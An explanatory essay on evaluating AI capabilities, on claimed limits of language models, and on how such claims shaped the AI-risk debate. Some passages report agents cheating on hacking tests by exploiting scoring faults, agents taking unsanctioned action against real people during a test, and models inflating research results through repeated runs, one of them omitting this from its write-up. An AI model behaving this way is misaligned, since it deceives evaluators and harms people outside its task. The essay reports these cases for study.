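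Budgets also affect comparisons with people. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, usually compares scores at a fixed level of spending. A researcher there argues in METR (2026) that comparing AI agents with people requires measuring both sides' spending in the same unit, such as dollars. He thinks that on most tasks today, agents' scores level off sooner than people's as spending rises. An agent may therefore outscore a person when each has $10 to spend, but score lower when each has $1,000.

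### Which failures should count?

Guidelines from METR (2024) divide failures by how easily someone could fix them. *Spurious* failures, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or a model refuses to try, have a simple remedy that works on nearly every task. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious remedy. *Trade-offs* have a remedy that may cause trouble elsewhere, as when telling an agent to check every step prevents mistakes but may use up its tokens. METR advises testers to fix or excuse all spurious failures, and to make an honest attempt to fix the real ones using a separate set of practice tasks.

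METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses, and the categories can be hard to apply. METR counts giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure. But the agent that answered 49 entries out of millions also ignored a plain warning, which a tester could reasonably call a real weakness. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that excusing too many failures will overstate what a model can do.

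Sorting failures requires reading the records of what the agent did. AISI went through 6,390 of these records for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tool use, which a pass rate alone would not have shown.

No rule determines when testers should stop looking for ways to get better results from a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that there will always be some way to improve them. For dangerous abilities, it proposes that testers try about as hard as a motivated criminal would, since developers may rely on a model's failure in a test when they decide whether it is safe to release.

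### When a test finds an ability that isn't there

Passing a test proves that a system has an ability only if a system without it couldn't have passed. Suppose a capable system passes 30 percent of the time and an incapable one passes 20 percent of the time, by luck or by some trick. If the probability that a system has the ability starts at 50 percent, one success raises it to only 60 percent.

Testers can give the answer away without noticing. In the early 1900s a Berlin horse, Clever Hans, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, until a psychologist showed that it was reacting to small movements its questioners made when it reached the right number. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of openly telling models whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Someone who doesn't know the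 answer can't give such feedback, but a hacker can see whether an attack has worked, so the feedback is realistic in tests of hacking.

The answers may also have been in the training data, as may have happened when Claude explained Bar-Hillel's pen. METR suggests looking for long passages that match a published solution, or for a high score alongside a poor grasp of the task. Agents can also score well without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. CAISI, its American counterpart, warns that spot checks may not catch cheating and encourages testers to report how they reviewed their records.

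Selective reporting can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. A model that guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has a 5.5 percent chance of getting at least eight right. If a tester tries 20 different prompts and the results are independent, the chance that at least one prompt reaches eight is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68 percent. A tester who publishes only the best score will seem to have elicited a hidden ability. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol under which testers register their plans in advance. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent answers from leaking, and report the attempts that failed as well as those that worked.

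### What a report of a negative result should state

Someone reading about a failure needs enough detail to estimate how often a capable system would have passed. The report should therefore give:

- the exact model, its settings and the date of the test
- the prompts, tools and any further training, including the versions that didn't help
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, how often the model reached them, and whether its score was still rising there
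- the number of attempts, since even a system that succeeds 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row
- the causes of the failures, from reading the records, and which ones the testers excused
- how people, or a model known to have the ability, did in the same set-up

The last item is the most direct check on the test. METR suggests running the whole procedure on a familiar model, and perhaps on a password-locked one, to see whether it finds abilities the model is known to have. METR also wants testers to state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally to let another team try to improve it.

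Testers can also decline to draw a conclusion. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well agents summarise medical evidence, some agents kept reaching a limit of 40 messages. The researchers repeated the affected tasks with a limit of 80 and found that the ranking depended on the limit, so they didn't present the ranking as a property of the models.

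## Which limits asserted of language models have held?

Since 2020, people have also made claims about what language models can't do. Tests can refute those about performance, such as the claim that models can't multiply long numbers. But a sceptic can maintain that models don't understand, however well they perform. One of the best-known claims is about both performance and understanding.

### Meaning from text alone

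Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, and the training text contains only the words.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It copes with small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would have nothing useful to say, because it has never connected the word "bear" with bears. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave useless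 answers to a similar plea.

The octopus story was wrong as a forecast of what language models would be able to say. Current chatbots give sensible answers to its question about the bear. The octopus had read only two people's messages, but language models are trained on survival guides and many descriptions of bears.

The claim about principle is harder to judge. It doesn't cover today's chatbots, because developers also train them on pictures, people's ratings of answers, and whether a program ran correctly. Bender and Koller allowed that such data might supply meaning. For a system trained only on text, their opponents can reply that people's intentions affect what they write, so a good enough predictor must work out those intentions. Bender and Koller can answer that finding patterns among words is not the same as connecting them to anything else. No test score decides between these positions.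 *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the debate, notes that the claim has sometimes caused "outright confusion".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, chose an example that a test could settle. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 came out fourteen months later and answered such questions correctly. Most of its training text dated from before September 2021, so it probably did not get the answer from the interview. (It had also learned from pictures, so it was not a pure test of text.)

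LeCun may have been right that no text explains that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but a model can combine what it learns from writing about trays, ships' decks and removal vans. His broader view was that text is a poor source of physical knowledge and that machines should learn by watching the world. A model's correct answer about the table doesn't refute that view, since describing a push is much easier than controlling a robot's hand.

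### Long chains of exact steps

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked language models to multiply. GPT-4 got 59 percent of products right when both numbers had three digits, and almost none when both had five. The researchers also proved that errors must accumulate under certain conditions.

Suppose a model multiplies a four-digit number by an *n*-digit number as children do at school, one digit at a time, and then adds the *n* partial results. If it gets each partial result wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

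(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 percent per digit, the chance of making no errors is 82 percent for 20 digits but only 13 percent for 200. Wrong partial results could still add up to the right total by luck, but the proof shows that the chance of this is less than 10⁴ × 0.1ⁿ for n digits, which is negligible for 20 digits. As the numbers get longer, the model becomes almost certain to fail.

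The theorem is correct, and it applies equally to a person working by hand who makes mistakes at a steady rate and never checks the work. But the error rate need not be 1 percent, and a model can also use a calculator. At one error in 10,000, the model would get 98 percent of the 200-digit problems right. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and two colleagues trained a small model with GPT-2's design to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy, without writing out any steps.

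Two years after Dziri's paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, drew a stronger conclusion from tests on puzzles. The researchers compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did about as well or better, with less text. On harder ones the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both scored zero, and the researchers wrote that both faced "the same fundamental limitations".

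Alex Lawsen soon replied with *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He had Claude Opus write most of it and later described it as a joke, but some of its objections were serious. If each move takes about ten tokens to write down, 15 discs require more than 300,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. The Apple researchers had also included river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. These puzzles have no solution, but the researchers counted them as failures by the models. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, they wrote it correctly. He concluded that the tests could not distinguish an inability to reason from an inability to write out so many moves.

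These objections remove the largest puzzles from the evidence, but not the collapse itself. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, and the models were already failing there. Ordinary slips might explain much of this. With an error rate of 0.5 percent per move and no corrections, the chance of a perfect solution falls steeply:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
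|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A graph of these figures would show a sudden drop, although the solver is equally reliable at every move. But slips don't explain why the models also failed small river crossings that take only about a dozen moves, or why they wrote less working on the hardest puzzles than on somewhat easier ones, although they had tokens left. The experiment therefore found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but it gave no reason to think that later models, or the same models with other tools, must share it.

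### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but answered correctly only a third of the time when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

To rule out other explanations, researchers invented celebrities and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. The same models could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the failure was in what they had stored during training.

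Much of this comes from how the models are trained. Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so their training teaches them to go from the name to the film but never from the film to the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns this way, with GLM, which learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides. On one reversal task, Llama got 0 percent right and GLM about 80 percent. Changing Llama's further training raised its score by about 70 points.

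Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, tried a simpler remedy: they trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Barrington's sentence would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computing. Golovneva and colleagues also explained that more text alone doesn't solve the problem because most facts appear only a few times, even on the whole internet, and often in only one order.

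The original test also missed some of what the models had learned. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports that models could often pick the right name from a list, at least when the training sentences put the name first. The narrow finding has held, and it probably still applies to rare facts in models with standard training. The broader conclusion, that neural networks can't learn that a relation works both ways, is wrong.

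### Tests designed to be hard

Researchers also build benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) that current models mostly fail. A low score means only that the models tested can't do most of the tasks yet, but people often cite it as evidence of a more lasting limit.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (2020) | About 90% (December 2025) |
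| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 91% (2026 contest winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% (December 2026) |
| FrontierMath (2024) | Below 2% (November 2024) | 94% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index (2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example that every enclosed area becomes yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued for years that larger language models alone would not solve such puzzles. He was partly right, because the high scores came from models that had further training in reasoning or that wrote and tested programs.

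Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in the contest that ended in December. The winning programs ran offline, so they could not have called a larger model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard using a freely available model on four modest processors. Several agents independently wrote programs to reproduce the example grids, and another agent inspected and revised their solutions.

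ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. Scores depend heavily on how much the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official software. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI's software kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

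The organisers later tested both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its reasoning. The model also cost less to run with its reasoning preserved. The stricter arrangement treats all models alike, but human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the higher score is a fairer comparison with them. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

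Doing well in a new game doesn't prove that a model improves with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models learn from repeatedly playing Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. Three leading models of the time failed to improve after as many as 30 games, even though they could write down lessons for themselves. The models tested were older than GPT-6 Astra, so the two results don't contradict each other.

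When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected its problems to "resist AIs for several years at least", but they did so for less than two years.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues collected real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and had people judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly three in five projects.

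In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on office tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title lead Epoch's index of general ability.

When a model scores well on a test, critics often respond by naming a new one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game", in which people deny ever having doubted what AI has just done. The complaint is fair against anyone who promised to reconsider and then didn't. But a harder test can also correct a real mistake, such as taking success at coloured-grid puzzles as proof that a model could do an architect's job.

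### New mathematics

The claim that language models can't produce new mathematics has been the most completely disproved. Many people inferred it from how the models work. In a 2021 paper, Emily Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string together words by probability without reference to meaning. It seemed to follow that the models could only rearrange existing proofs.

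OpenAI says that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. On 6 October the company released 372 further results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists some that matter most to computer scientists, including a proof that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory. Another result settles a question that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected.

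The Unique Games Conjecture is the best test of whether the proofs contain new ideas. It concerns long lists of equations such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3, in clock arithmetic with *p* hours. If all the equations can be true at once, finding a solution is easy, because we can give one variable any value and use the equations to work out the values of those linked to it. If 1 percent of the equations are wrong, this method fails, because one wrong equation spoils every value that depends on it. The conjecture was that, for a large enough *p*, finding values that satisfy even 1 percent of such a list is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as satisfiability.

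Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the proof on the night of its release. She told Aaronson, her husband, that it used a "completely new bizarre code", a way of representing solutions so that errors are easy to detect. A system that could only rearrange existing proofs would not have found this code. She also found the proof so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help. By the end of October she had studied it closely with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that she then lectured for three hours on the obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts and how the new code avoids them.

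More proofs followed in November. Physical Superintelligence, a startup using an unreleased Claude model, proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2009. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he advised against being confident that it was, and woke the next morning to news of a proof. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

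Three days later Anthropic, followed within hours by OpenAI, proved a limit on computation. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*, and both have versions for larger tables. Quick methods exist for the determinant of a large table, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* rows. The proofs show that no method of calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps below a fixed power of *n*. Aaronson notes that computer scientists had considered proving this a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

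These successes don't show that AI can do everything a mathematician does. People had posed all the problems and stated them precisely. OpenAI published only the problems its models solved, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Aaronson was surprised that the quantum conjecture was missing from the October release, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. People were also close to some of the results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone as rumours of the AI proof spread. A correct proof also doesn't settle Bender and Koller's question about meaning, because one can accept the proof and still deny that the program understands it.

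### Research without a proof checker

In most research, no program can check whether an answer is right, and researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth doing. Two studies from 2026 tested agents on this kind of work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the resulting papers on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

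The agents did the engineering well. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents did badly at deciding what to do with those ideas. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, taking its own failed attempts for a limit. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

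The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software and saw most of the same failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

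Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. They disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to abandon an idea. Acceptance at a top conference is a demanding standard, since most human submissions are rejected too.

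Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a measurable goal instead of reviewers. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to further train a language model, and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised processors and no internet access. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of that method's gain, but it slowed training, and in equal time it achieved only 15 percent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

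Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs, so that chance would sometimes produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such dishonesty in their agents' final papers, so this behaviour may depend on the model or on having a score to raise.

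The training data for newer models probably described the human method. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method without crediting it and scored higher than any other model, but lower than the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. Coming up with the idea is therefore not the only difficulty.

The comparison was harsh, because Owen and Bye chose an invention that had already succeeded. They didn't give the same task to human researchers, most of whom might also have failed. Fable 5's result is also a doubtful measure of what such a model could do, because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

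Together, the studies support the conclusion that the agents of mid-2026 could do the engineering for a research project but couldn't be trusted to choose its direction or report its results without supervision. They don't show that agents will always need human guidance, or that AI can't do original work, which the proofs of that autumn contradict. They also don't show that AI isn't speeding up research, since people can supply the direction and let agents do the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

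### Where the claims stand

Some of the claims below are the broad versions that readers took from narrower findings.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No language model will learn that an object moves with the table under it | Fell | GPT-4 answered correctly in 2023 |
| Language models can't multiply long numbers | Fell | Better training, or a calculator |
| Language models can't solve unfamiliar puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Fell | Scores of 91 to 100% on the two newest versions |
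| Language models can't produce new mathematics | Fell | Proofs of long-open conjectures, with new methods |
| A long calculation fails if each step has a fixed chance of error and nobody checks it | Holds | Proved, but the error rate can fall |
| A model trained only on "A is B" often can't recall "B is A" | Holds for standard training | Other training methods largely remove the problem |
| AI can't yet meet a professional's standard in most remote work | Holds for now | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% |
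| AI agents can't yet run an open-ended research project alone | Holds for the agents tested | Few tasks, and newer models exist |
| A system trained only on text can't learn meaning | Not settled | Depends on what counts as meaning |
| Reasoning models must collapse on complex enough puzzles | Not settled | Early 2025 models did, for several possible reasons |
| Language models can't improve through practice | Not settled | They failed at one board game, but models have changed since |

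## How have claims of limits shaped the debate on AI risk?

Claims of limits have reassured people since the first programs that learned, because AI can't do harm through an ability it lacks. Developers now justify releasing new models by citing tests the models failed. It is harder to establish how far such claims have changed anyone's mind. Their influence is documented in a few cases, where people wrote that a supposed limit was their reason for not worrying. More often, a negative verdict on AI's abilities and a lack of worry only appeared at the same time, so a connection is plausible at best.

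### Wiener, Samuel and the aims of machines

In 1952 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw no great harm in computers. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program learned from play, attributed this complacency partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel was an opponent writing almost thirty years later, but he quoted Wiener's statement that machines were "at a much lower level of organization and complexity" than people.

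By 1960 Wiener had changed his mind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in. He wrote that many people, whom he did not name, took this to mean that a machine must always stay under human control, and had therefore "pooh-poohed the dangers."

Wiener's counterexample was checkers programs that learn. Such a program scores a position by weighting features like the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then adjusts the weights to fit the games it has won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener added that machines work so fast that people may understand what one is doing only after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning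 that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might likewise win "on points" by sacrificing the nation's survival.

None of these dangers requires a machine more intelligent than people. Wiener still thought the brain would remain superior at some level for a long time.

Samuel replied in Science that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel was denying that machines have aims of their own, but he did not doubt that they could become skilful.

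Samuel's argument didn't answer Wiener's main point, because the bottle factory does exactly what its owner specified. Samuel needed to show that programmers can foresee what will follow from their instructions, and learning programs like his own suggested that they often can't. People don't even write the rules that language models follow. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an incident during a routine hacking test in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Someone who agrees with Samuel can still trace every such action to training that people chose, but that is little comfort if nobody chose the action itself.

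Newspapers did report IBM's side. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 article headlined "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". It is unclear whether this calmed many readers. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, still opened a long article for Fortune with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice.

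Belief in limits could also make people more worried. The psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote in 1963 that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people (quoted in Hong 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*). He thought computer intelligence did not grow and had no emotional basis. He considered this harmless in technical work but extremely important if anyone used computers to make social decisions. Many critics of automated decisions reason the same way today.

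### Good's explosion and Papert's complaint

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, published the argument that later writers on AI risk built on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

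A sceptic can reject this argument at its first step by denying that anyone will build the machine. Good wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. He wrote that human survival depended on building it early, so he wasn't mainly issuing a warning. According to James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Good decided only in 1998 that "survival" should probably read "extinction".

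In his 1968 memo on Dreyfus, Seymour Papert gave a technical reply and also complained that many people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions, with no concern for the quality of the arguments. He sympathised with those who feared that technology threatened society and people's image of themselves. But he wrote that "the steady encroachment of the computer must be faced", and he thought it cowardly to answer that fear by hiring philosophers to promise that computers could advance no further.

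Papert accused people of believing in limits because the belief was comfortable. His evidence was conversations with unnamed colleagues, and he was not neutral, since Dreyfus was attacking his field. He was concerned with culture and social change, and didn't mention machines escaping human control.

### Did the AI winters reduce concern?

There is little evidence that ALPAC, Lighthill or the later slump made people less worried about dangerous AI. ALPAC dealt with translation budgets, and Lighthill dealt with which research Britain should fund. Some effect is plausible, since people who read that AI was failing would have had less reason to fear it, but nobody seems to have documented one.

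Two facts suggest that claims of limits did not have a large effect on the debate. First, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that most of AI's pioneers had not considered that their work might be risky. They were the field's greatest optimists and were writing before any AI winter, so negative verdicts on AI can't have caused their lack of concern. Second, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave one of the best-known warnings during the slump that followed the collapse of expert systems. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

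### "Not for decades" as a reason to wait

In the 2010s, people who cited AI's limits to play down its risks usually argued that AI was not yet advanced enough to worry about. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might become a problem one day, but nobody had yet set foot on the planet, so he saw no way to work on the problem productively.

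Ng was making both a forecast and a claim about research, and either could be true without the other. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His comparison holds only if people are deliberately trying to build such AI, as several companies had already said they were.

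The clearest attempt to turn dates into reassurance came in September 2016 from Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. He asked fellows of the main American AI association when they thought "superintelligence", as Bostrom defined it, would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 people who replied:

| Expected arrival | Respondents |
|---|---|
| By 2026 | 0 |
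| Between 2026 and 2041 | 6 |
| After 2041 | 54 |
| Never | 20 |

Etzioni published the results under a headline stating that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. But he had asked them when they expected it, and someone who expects a dangerous machine in thirty years may well be worried about it. Russell was worried, and AI Impacts notes that he had answered "more than 25 years."

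Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not addressed Bostrom's reasons for thinking such a machine would be dangerous. According to FHI, the Oxford institute Dafoe was associated with, they also compared the survey with an earlier one by Bostrom and Vincent Müller and found similar results. Etzioni responded constructively and apologised. Only the answers of the quarter who said "never" would, if correct, have supported his headline.

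Governments used the same kind of forecast. In October 2016 a White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, stated that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades" and that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". This is the best-documented case of a negative forecast entering policy, because the same official document contains both the forecast and the advice. But the report also argued that the right policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, so the advice might have been the same even if the report had predicted an earlier arrival.

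A month earlier, the panel behind Stanford University's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had developed machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to do so soon. The word "imminent" carefully limited the claim to the situation in 2016, but the claim gave no indication of how much warning readers would get.

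In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes reacting socially acceptable, and that no event would do this for AI. He cited a 1960s experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when two other people in the room calmly ignored it. Yudkowsky added that even insiders can misjudge how far off an advance is. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew.

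Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 percent on *Winograd schemas*, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what "it" refers to. The prediction held for the two years, but soon afterwards, in 2019, researchers at Etzioni's institute reported scores of around 90 percent.

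A forum post, *new article from oren etzioni*, shows that Etzioni proposed his own warning signs, including self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited tests of language such as Winograd schemas. Programs already scored high on Winograd schemas by then, but few people took this as a warning, and some researchers questioned whether the programs had acquired common sense. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that people won't agree on a warning sign. It doesn't show that dangerous AI is near, and he didn't say it did.

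### Underclaiming and overclaiming

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University who later joined Anthropic, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that his colleagues were exaggerating the weaknesses of AI. In one of his examples, from 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages that sixteen programs had to answer questions about, and the programs' average score fell from 75 to 36 percent. Researchers kept citing the result as a fact about current systems after newer ones had become much harder to distract. Bowman feared that people who heard such claims would fail to prepare for the harm more capable systems could do, and that researchers would lose credibility when the claims proved false. He documented the misleading citations, but their effect on preparation was his inference.

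Other critics thought exaggerating AI's strength did more harm. In March 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, Emily Bender and her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper published a reply. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from harms companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

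Both complaints can be correct. A company may oversell a transcription program that invents sentences while a researcher underrates what next year's model will do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, in experiments with 10,800 people published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured the attention of newspaper readers, but legislators and funders have limited time and money and may still have to choose which risks to address.

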